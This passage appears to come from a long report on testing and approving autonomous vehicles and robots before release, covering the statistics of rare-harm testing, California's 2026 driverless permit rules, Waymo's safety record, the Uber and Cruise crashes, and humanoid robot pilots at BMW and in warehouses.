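| Injuries and illnesses in all private industry (2.3) | 260,000 hours |
| Reported road injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| Road deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |

Ten robots working around the clock would need almost three years to reach 260,000 hours. One injury raises the requirement to about 412,000 hours, and a second raises it to about 547,000.

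Even this benchmark is lenient. It includes all work-related injuries and illnesses, from back strain to slips on wet floors, so a robot that only matched it would add as much harm per hour as an average worker already suffers from all causes on the job. A hospital that wanted the robot to add no more than a tenth of that would need 2.6 million hours in which the robot harmed no one.

Requiring zero injuries during testing also rejects many good robots. A robot with half the permitted injury rate has only a 22 percent chance of finishing the required hours without an injury, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance. Developers can fairly object to this, but the remedy is an even longer test that permits a few injuries.

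### Driving to safety

*Driving to Safety*, a classic 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles even if they caused no deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

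The 275 million miles are a minimum, because that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the 100 cars roughly 500 years. If the cars were only 5 percent better, the distance would be 215 billion miles. A developer could not realistically prove such a small improvement by test-driving alone.

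Fleets have since grown enough to answer part of the question. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than its benchmark for human drivers. Based on its figures, it had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the multiplier in the formula is 7.75, so the true rate of such crashes is probably below 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

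The company calculated these figures itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 percent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The results varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

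Waymo says that it still has too few miles to compare its fatality rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of proving a difference.

Waymo's total also combines every software release since the service began. The company explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring how much good the service has done so far, but a regulator deciding on next month's release needs to know about that release. Waymo also collected nearly all of these miles after putting driverless cars on the road, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow the first cars.

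### Twenty out of twenty

Robot developers often report how many times a robot completed a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Setting p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.86, so 20 successes in 20 trials show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is at least 86 percent. One failure among the 20 lowers this bound to 78 percent. The bound is also 78 percent for the humanoid that Ding and colleagues brought to a balanced stand in all 12 trials. To support a claim of at least 99 percent, a developer needs 299 successes in a row.

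Comparing two robots takes more trials, because chance affects both scores. Engineers usually compare policies, a policy being the trained program that chooses a robot's movements. The standard formula for the number of trials per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. For success rates of 90 and 95 percent,

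n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Robotics researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, because someone has to reset the scene each time. That is enough to find large differences. When they compared an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials, their tests needed only 17 to 23 trials of each to distinguish them. But smaller differences can take far more trials. An open model called Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials, and in 59 of 100 after they made distracting objects more common. They could not tell from any test whether the distractions had mattered. They estimate that a reliable answer would take about 500 trials in each condition if those were the true rates.

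A gate that requires a new version to be "no worse than the last" will let through fairly large drops in success rate if it uses only 50 trials. For a hospital robot, a drop from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of failures.

### Checking the results too often

People naturally check the score as trials come in, but stopping when they like the result makes a false pass more likely. As in drug trials, five looks at the data raise the chance of a false pass from 5 percent to about 14 percent. This is less than the 23 percent for five independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data. With no limit on the number of looks, a false pass is eventually certain.

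The limits for harm have the same weakness. Suppose a robot injures people at exactly the maximum permitted rate. If the test requires 260,000 hours without an injury, the robot has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tester extends the run to 412,000 hours after one injury and to 547,000 after a second, applying the correct formula each time, that chance rises to 9.4 percent. Repeated applications have a larger effect. A developer who submits 20 unsafe versions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

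Sequential tests keep the error rate within its limit by accounting in advance for every look at the results. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues repeatedly ran an ordinary fixed-size test on simulated results, its error rate exceeded the 5 percent limit. Their method, STEP, requires the tester to set a maximum number of trials. It then divides the 5 percent equally among those trials and calculates beforehand which scores justify stopping after each one.

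A newer method needs no maximum and is easier to follow. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test called N-SCORE that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets part of it on the new policy in each round, in which both policies attempt the task. The stake is then multiplied by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the share that the tester chose to bet before the round. If the stake ever reaches $20, the tester stops and declares the new policy better.

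If the new policy is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake cannot grow on average. The chance that it ever grows from $1 to $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above $1. This keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5 percent no matter how often anyone looks. With half the stake on each bet, eight wins in a row are enough to pass, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If there is one loss, ten wins are needed.

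For five real-world tasks that would have taken 500 trials with a fixed plan, STEP would have needed 376. N-SCORE needed 286, because it could use partial credit for completing some of a task's steps. In simulation, the saving with partial credit was about 70 percent. Partial credit makes sense for comparing two versions of a policy that clears a counter, but a safety gate should use it with care, because a partly completed task can be unsafe, as when a robot lifts a patient only nine tenths of the way to a chair.

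When several policies are compared, the 5 percent error limit has to cover every pair, and ten policies make 45 pairs. The usual method divides the 5 percent equally among the pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives larger shares to the pairs that look easiest to separate, then reassigns each settled pair's share to the remaining pairs. This took up to 50 percent fewer real trials than other rigorous methods.

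Sequential tests don't reduce the number of clean hours that the rule of three requires. If a sequential test could approve a robot after fewer, a robot exactly at the limit would have more than a 5 percent chance of being approved, which would violate the test's guarantee. Sequential tests save effort when robots differ clearly in something that happens often, so they help less with serious injuries, which should be rare.

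### Near misses and staged dangers

Testers can count near misses, which are more common than injuries. If a robot has 100 near misses for every injury, a hospital could estimate the injury rate in about a hundredth of the hours it would need if it counted injuries. But the estimate depends on that ratio. If there is really one injury for every 20 near misses, the robot is five times as dangerous as estimated. An update can also change the ratio. For instance, it might teach the robot to leave more space when it passes people but not change the way it pulls on infusion lines. Near misses would then fall without any reduction in the worst injuries.

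Interventions also prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened without them. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars try to work this out afterwards by analysing what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. How reliable the answer is depends on the analysis.

Testers can gather evidence about a rare danger faster by staging it than by waiting for it. Suppose a patient steps out of a doorway in front of the robot once every 1,000 hours. If testers stage this 300 times with a dummy and the robot always stops, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per 100 encounters, or one per 100,000 hours. Waiting for the same evidence on the ward would take 300,000 hours. Staging is probably the most efficient method in robot testing, but each result covers only the situation staged. Testers have to know how often that situation occurs to convert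 the result into a rate per hour, and they can't stage a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer who knows which situations will be staged can also train the robot to pass those tests.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but the test doesn't cover mistakes that only a machine would make, because the original crashes all involved human drivers.

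### What a simulator can tell a gate

Simulated trials cost almost nothing, so a developer can run millions. But Snyder, Badithela and colleagues call simulation an imperfect proxy, and Badithela and colleagues treat trials on real hardware as the standard for checking it.

Simulated and real scores can be hard to compare directly. In the 2025 experiments, one version of Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 real trials, but put a spoon on a towel in about 8 percent of 500 trials in a simulated kitchen. Because the tasks differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the simulator. A fair comparison requires running the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on real robots.

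Researchers often report the correlation between simulated and real scores, but a high correlation doesn't mean the simulated success rates are accurate. Suppose three policies succeed 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time in reality and 20, 25 and 30 percent in a simulator. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet every simulated rate is at least 40 points too low. The simulator can still help a developer choose the best version, but a gate with a threshold needs the actual rate. A safety gate needs the rate of rare failures, where a small error in how the simulator models friction or a person's movements could matter most.

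Testers can use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. They run the same set of scenes in simulation and in reality, then adjust the simulated score by the average difference. How much this helps depends on how often the real and simulated outcomes match in individual trials. For a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time, even a very good simulator that predicts the outcome correctly in 95 of 100 trials would only about halve the number of real trials needed.

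AnyRank uses simulation more cautiously. The simulated scores decide only how the error limit is initially shared among the pairs, and the tester must fix those shares before the first real trial. If the simulator is wrong, the tester wastes some trials, but the chance of a wrong ranking stays below the limit. Approvers should prefer this arrangement where possible, because they don't have to trust the developer's simulator.

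### Borrowed evidence

Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to count what people already believe. The tester starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible injury rates, and updates it with the test results. Suppose an expert's prior has an average of one injury per 200,000 hours and makes higher rates steadily less likely (an exponential curve). After T clean hours, the upper limit is

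r = 3.0 / (200,000 + T)

The expert's opinion counts as much as 200,000 clean hours. With it, the robot needs only 60,000 hours of testing to show that it matches the workplace rate, but more than three quarters of the total then comes from belief rather than testing. This may be justified if the belief comes from years of experience with similar machines. But manufacturers have an incentive to be optimistic, so an approver should ask how many hours the prior is worth and who supplied it. The prior must also give every possible fault some probability, because no amount of data can revise a probability of zero.

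An earlier version of the same robot seems to be a more reliable source of evidence. A hospital might have 260,000 clean hours with last year's model and want to count them towards this year's. It can count them in full only if the update made nothing worse, which is what the test is meant to find out. As a compromise, it can discount the old hours, for example by counting each as a tenth of a new one, for a total of 26,000. No formula gives the right discount, but it should probably be large when the developer has retrained the whole model and small when the only change is a new battery.

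These methods work best together because they tend to fail for different reasons. A robot that does well in staged tests, has few near misses on the ward and behaves there as the simulator predicted is probably safer than one that does well on only one of these measures. But each method replaces hours of observation with an assumption, and the case that a robot won't cause rare, serious harm will rest mostly on those assumptions.

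### Why the gate must limit exposure

Testing before release cannot rule out rare, serious harm. A hospital can still control how much harm an undetected fault could do. If a robot has worked for T clean hours and the next stage lasts S hours, the highest expected number of injuries that the record has not excluded is

3.0 × S / T

For a robot with 1,000 clean hours, the limit is 0.3 injuries if the next stage is 100 hours and three if it is another 1,000 hours. If the manufacturer sells the robot to dozens of hospitals that together use it for 100,000 hours, the limit is 300, even though the robot and the evidence are the same. The formula assumes that the next stage resembles the last, so a move to a new ward or task calls for a shorter stage than the formula gives.

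Stages can grow quickly as long as nothing goes wrong. An operator who doubles the total hours at each gate gets from 1,000 to 256,000 in eight steps. But each doubling could bring up to three injuries that the earlier record did not rule out, which may be acceptable for bruises but not for deaths. For the worst injuries, the operator needs smaller steps or a physical limit on the robot, such as a lower speed, that makes those injuries less likely whatever the software does.

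Developers may object that slow expansion also causes deaths if the machine is safer than the people it replaces. This argument is serious for cars, and Waymo's record strengthens it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) counters with the risk that a crash by a car released too early could provoke a backlash big enough to stop the industry. The developers' argument is weaker for a ward robot that mainly saves nurses some walking, since few patients would die without it.

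Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about exposure and suggested pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules, with safety boards reviewing the results on a fixed schedule.

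## Permits for driverless vehicles

California has done roughly what Kalra and Paddock recommended. A company there tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then sells rides or cars to the public. Few regulators have watched a physically acting AI agent in public for as long as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In 2012, legislators ordered the DMV to regulate autonomous vehicles. The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). Its rules for driverless cars took effect in 2018.

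### The three permits

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted a thorough revision. Under the old rules, a company applying to deploy its cars had to summarise its testing, but no minimum distance applied. The new rules set one for each phase. Testing is the subject of California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's regulations, and deployment of California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8. For a fully driverless service, the steps are:

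| Permit | In the driver's seat | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, heavy vehicles | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None | None | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver | No |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver | Yes, with a second agency's permission |

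California used to exclude heavy vehicles, meaning those rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Their makers may now drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 required miles in other states. Makers of light vehicles must drive all their required miles in California, because the DMV considers streets such as San Francisco's unusually complex. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles per phase.

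To get the first permit, a company must already have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble its intended operating domain, and must be able to pay $5 million in damages. Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, have a nearly clean driving record and be trained on the system. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not charge them.

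### What an applicant submits

At every gate, the company must describe its safety case, covering 14 topics listed by the DMV, including the operating domain, test methods, maintenance, remote staff, cybersecurity and the car's behaviour after a crash. For the driverless permits, the company must also submit a year of data on crashes and hard braking, and explain how the car will stop safely if its software fails. Remote staff must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and the company must give firefighters instructions that include where they can safely cut into the vehicle. Someone at the company must sign the deployment documents under penalty of perjury.

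DMV staff then review the application and may consult outside experts. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department wants a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department can ask for more. An expert who sees only the description can judge whether the argument is coherent, but will struggle to tell whether the tests behind it were sound.

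The DMV must approve deployment if the application is complete and the testing satisfies the agency that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The old standard required the vehicles to be "safe to operate on public roads". The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, an industry standard for the safety of car electronics, defines it as a risk that is unacceptable under society's moral concepts, but gives no numerical threshold.

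California specifies in great detail the evidence a company must provide, but leaves the threshold for approval to the judgment of DMV staff. This vague standard lets the DMV judge a slow shuttle and a 40-tonne truck under the same rule, and become stricter as the technology improves. But a company cannot know in advance what crash rate would make it fail, and outsiders cannot check whether the DMV treated two applicants alike.

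### New incident data and new limits

California's DMV used to collect reports of disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. It dropped them because they included routine and precautionary takeovers, and so were of little use for judging safety. Companies now report when a system failure makes the test driver take over. They also report "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it remotely. Hard braking must be reported if a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at 5 metres per second squared or more for at least half a second.

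These measures are better than disengagements, but the first one leaves the company some discretion. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. If a test driver brakes to prevent a bad turn while every component is working as designed, the company could argue that nothing failed. But a regulator needs to know about poor decisions by working software before allowing the car to operate without a driver.

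Waymo proposed that companies report how their collision rates compare with those of human drivers. The DMV declined because only large fleets have enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, and because it wants to spot problems in near real time.

The DMV also gained powers short of suspension. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit a company's fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions. The regulations also let it restrict hours or require a test driver in the car again. Requiring a test driver returns the car to an earlier stage, as a good stopping rule should. However, the DMV has set no trigger in advance, such as a number of injuries per million miles.

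### Permission to charge a fare

A company with a DMV deployment permit still needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired transport, to run a taxi service. The commission approves trial rides and paid rides separately. Applicants must hold the matching DMV permit and submit a passenger safety plan that covers situations such as someone falling ill in a car with no driver. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change these requirements.

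The division gives the public two chances to stop an unsafe service, and the commission can consider problems that vehicle tests miss, such as whether a passenger in a wheelchair can get in. But each agency can also assume that the other has examined the difficult questions. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

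### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Since the state's threshold is vague, the most detailed gate is the company's own. Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* sets out guidelines for approving each new software release. Reviewers assess a release against criteria covering hardware and software reliability, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic law, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car obstructs traffic. The release must be acceptable on every criterion, so fewer collisions can't make up for weak cybersecurity.

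Two of the criteria concern crashes directly. For one, Waymo uses simulation and road data to predict how often the new release would collide and how badly people would be hurt. For the other, it stages dangerous situations on test tracks and in simulation, and compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road, a standard few real drivers meet. In results Waymo released in 2022, its software avoided 75 percent of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes in which another driver had made the first mistake, and the model driver avoided 62.5 percent.

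Senior staff then decide whether to approve the release. The process is more demanding than California's mileage rule, and it applies to the release that will go on the road. But Waymo has published the criteria without the passing scores, and the staff who decide work for the company, which loses money if they say no. A regulator could fix the first problem without revealing trade secrets by requiring the company to file its passing scores confidentially before it runs the tests.

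### How good is Waymo's record?

Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check, separate from its process for deciding whether a release is ready. They are still the best evidence that a driverless service can be safe at scale. The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes covers all those in which a Waymo car was in traffic and made contact with another vehicle, a person or an object, regardless of fault.

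Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. This last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because the estimate is national and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower, compared with 82 percent with the adjustment.

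The choice of city matters more, because the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo consequently reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. IIHS, the insurers' institute, studied Waymo independently and found the opposite order for crashes that people would normally report to the police, with reductions of 35 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Los Angeles. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the figure for a single city deserves little weight.

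The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by its benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. These 88 crashes make up about half of Waymo's total.

Analysts also object that Waymo's cars travel only on city streets the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that the software drives better than a careful person. IIHS calls the results encouraging but considers the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports. Of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads in which the automation was driving,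 they judged only 22 percent serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Federal rules also don't require companies to report their mileage, but California's new rules do, and this may be their most useful provision.

### Tempe, 2018: a supervised stage without supervision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, so it was still more than 100 metres away.

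The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, to keep the two systems from interfering.

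Uber relied on the driver to respond to emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor oversight. The company had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

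A supervised stage is meant to let unready software drive in real traffic while a human supervisor keeps the risk low. In Tempe, the supervisor was the only real protection, and nobody tested whether she was providing it. Supervision also tends to get worse as the software improves. A gate for this stage should therefore require evidence about the supervisor as well as the machine, such as how quickly supervisors respond to faults the company deliberately introduces on a test track.

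Arizona did not require a permit. Uber had moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing in San Francisco without a permit. But California's rules might not have prevented Herzberg's death. Even the 2026 version requires a company to describe how it will reduce fatigue only for remote drivers, not for the test driver in an ordinary car. That driver must be attentive, but the rules do not require a camera or a second person to check.

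### Cruise, 2023: a failure after the last gate

By 2 October 2023, Cruise had passed every gate in California. That day, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then began pulling over to clear the lane, a response meant for minor crashes. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

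Pulling over is normally the safe response, much as cutting the power is for a stationary machine. In the Cruise accident it caused harm because the software had not detected that someone was under the car. San Francisco's county transportation authority cites the accident in arguing for higher mileage thresholds (SFCTA, 2025). The accident is weak evidence for raising them, because Cruise had already driven millions of miles without a driver, far beyond any threshold under discussion. A staged test with a dummy beneath the car would have been much more likely to expose the fault. The 2026 rules at least require companies to describe how their cars respond after a crash.

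Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection, and had relied on the video instead of telling officials about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

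The suspension power worked, but the DMV took three weeks to use it because it depended on the company for the facts. The 2026 rules let the department suspend a deployment permit for misleading information in any submission, including routine data reports. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules still don't require data from afterwards, when the dragging happened. The DMV should require cars to keep recording until someone has inspected the scene, and should receive a copy directly.

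### Texas and the United Kingdom

For years, Texas had hardly any gates for driverless vehicles. A 2017 law allowed them on its roads without approval from any state agency if they had insurance, registration and a recording device and could obey traffic laws. The law also barred cities from adding rules. Partly for this reason, driverless trucks advanced in Texas while California excluded them, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* notes.

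A second Texas law, passed in 2025 and enforced since May 2026, requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A company must certify that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and can stop safely if the software fails, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can now suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public, but it still does not require companies to go through a sequence of stages or drive a set number of test miles. According to Sidley, California is the only state that makes a specific number of miles a condition of a permit.

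Waymo's injury rate is, if anything, a little lower in Austin than in San Francisco or Los Angeles, so its record doesn't show that California's approach produces safer cars. One would expect this of a company that applies the same internal review everywhere. The legal gate should matter most for companies with weaker reviews, but there are no mileage figures to compare for them.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles that hold approved vehicles to at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, and closer to the attentive model driver in Waymo's tests. A named company takes legal responsibility for how an approved vehicle drives, and a service with nobody on board who could take over also needs a licensed operator. Giving the authorities false safety information or withholding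 safety information from them is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act states its goal more clearly than California's rules do, but officials still have to decide what evidence would show that software is careful and competent.

### Are the mileage thresholds arbitrary?

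The way California chose its 50,000-mile threshold supports critics who call it arbitrary. In an early draft, the California DMV wrote "X number of miles" and asked the public to suggest a figure. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the final number was based on the testing that successful applicants had done in the past. The threshold is not tied to a target for injuries, and it rules out only very dangerous cars.

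Some critics find the thresholds too lax, and others find them too burdensome. SFCTA says the thresholds "do not offer even the barest assurance of public safety". It calculates that 100 cars, each driving 25 miles a day, would finish a phase in 20 days and could go from the first supervised mile to full deployment in under two months. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, objects that minor changes to a trucking service, such as new operating hours or a few more local roads, would require the company to drive another 250,000 miles.

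The mileage rule has further weaknesses. It sets no maximum number of crashes and doesn't require the same software to drive all the miles. In the supervised phase, a clean record is also partly due to the driver.

A mileage requirement with a better statistical basis would mostly protect companies that already have large fleets. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do in Waymo's cities, a company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. That would take SFCTA's fleet of 100 cars 10 or 11 months, and a start-up with ten cars almost nine years. The DMV turned down Waymo's proposed measure because it, too, would have favored companies with large fleets.

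The stronger argument for the threshold is that it forces companies to test in sequence. A company cannot go straight from a demonstration to driving with no one in the driver's seat, and must produce data that the DMV can examine before each step. The DMV says it will not rely on mileage alone. The requirement is also a modest burden for established companies. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), so one phase for a light vehicle equals about half a percent of that total.

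On balance, the mileage threshold is worth keeping, as long as nobody presents it as proof of safety. It would be more useful if the company had to drive the miles with the software it intends to release, or explain why miles driven with older software still count. It would also help if the DMV added staged tests of rare dangers, including a person under the car.

The larger problem comes after deployment, because California's rules set no standard limit on how quickly a fleet may grow, and deployment permits don't expire, whereas testing permits last two years. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 50,000 miles every two hours. At that scale, a fault that testing was too short to reveal could injure several people within a day. The DMV can cap a fleet once it sees a problem, but it would do better to cap every new service from the start and raise the cap as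 injury data come in.

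## How general-purpose robots are released today

In California, a company needs a DMV permit to run driverless cars without a test driver. No comparable permit exists for general-purpose robots, so manufacturers and their first customers mostly decide for themselves when a robot is ready for more freedom. Makers of humanoid robots tend to follow similar steps, although a company can skip one.

| Step | What mainly keeps people safe | What companies tend to publish |
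|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trained staff, distance, emergency stops | Videos and success rates on chosen tasks |
| Fenced cell | Barriers, and sensors that stop the robot when someone enters | Items moved |
| Supervised pilot | Staff who can pause or stop the robot | Hours run, output, sometimes targets |
| Shared workspace | Limits on speed and force | Compliance with standards for ordinary robot arms, very little for humanoids |
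| Home | Light, soft bodies, banned tasks, remote operators | Videos and product descriptions |

### Behind the fence

In the laboratory, the people near the robot are employees who know roughly what it can do, while outsiders mostly see videos. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. It doesn't show how the robot handles the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe around people.

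The robot usually goes next to a part of a factory or warehouse that people stay out of while it is running. The American company Agility Robotics has done this with Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic boxes called totes. Its *Investor Relations* page describes the plan as "starting with structured industrial environments". In March 2025, the company announced a version of Digit with an emergency stop on its body, another on a wireless controller, and a "Category 1" stop. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped moving, then cuts the power, which suits a walking robot. The company's chief product officer said the upgrades showed a path for Digit and people to "one day work side by side".

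By 2026, Agility Robotics was saying that its robots "operate alongside teams" and citing "years of proven deployment data". These statements are compatible if "alongside" means in the same building. But in a staged deployment, a robot behind a barrier and a robot at the next workbench are at different stages, so a buyer should ask which one the data come from.

Agility reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025, which is good evidence that customers can use the robot for real work. But the fence around Digit makes most of its mistakes harmless to people, so the company learns how often the robot drops a tote and which parts wear out, but hardly anything about how it behaves when someone walks up to it. A long record in a fenced cell is therefore a reason to use Digit in more fenced cells, but little evidence that it is safe around people.

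### Figure 02 at BMW

The best-documented humanoid pilot took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with robots from the Californian company Figure AI. According to BMW Group (2024), a Figure 02 robot inserted sheet-metal parts into fixtures in the body shop during a first trial of several weeks, and a BMW board member described the aim as "determining possible applications for humanoid robots in production".

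A longer pilot followed. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that over 11 months the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. In each cycle, a robot took three metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Ordinary industrial robots then welded the parts.

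Figure set three targets for the job:

- Cycle time: 84 seconds in total, including 37 seconds for loading.
- Accuracy: all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift.
- Interventions: no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot.

Figure has published more than most robot companies, but for accuracy and interventions it has published only its targets, not its results. Readers can partly check the 84-second cycle time by dividing 1,250 hours of running time by 30,000 cars. This gives 150 seconds per car, well above 84. The robots may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, working slowly in the early months or standing still after a fault.

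The accuracy target also allows about four loading errors in a ten-hour shift, since a robot that completed a cycle every 84 seconds would complete about 428 cycles in that time. That may be tolerable for a welding fixture, where someone can remove a crooked part. None of the three targets concerns harm to people. Figure's account gives no count of injuries or near misses and does not describe what separated the robots from BMW's workers. Even if nobody was hurt, 1,250 hours of operation would be enough to rule out only injury rates above about one every 400 hours.

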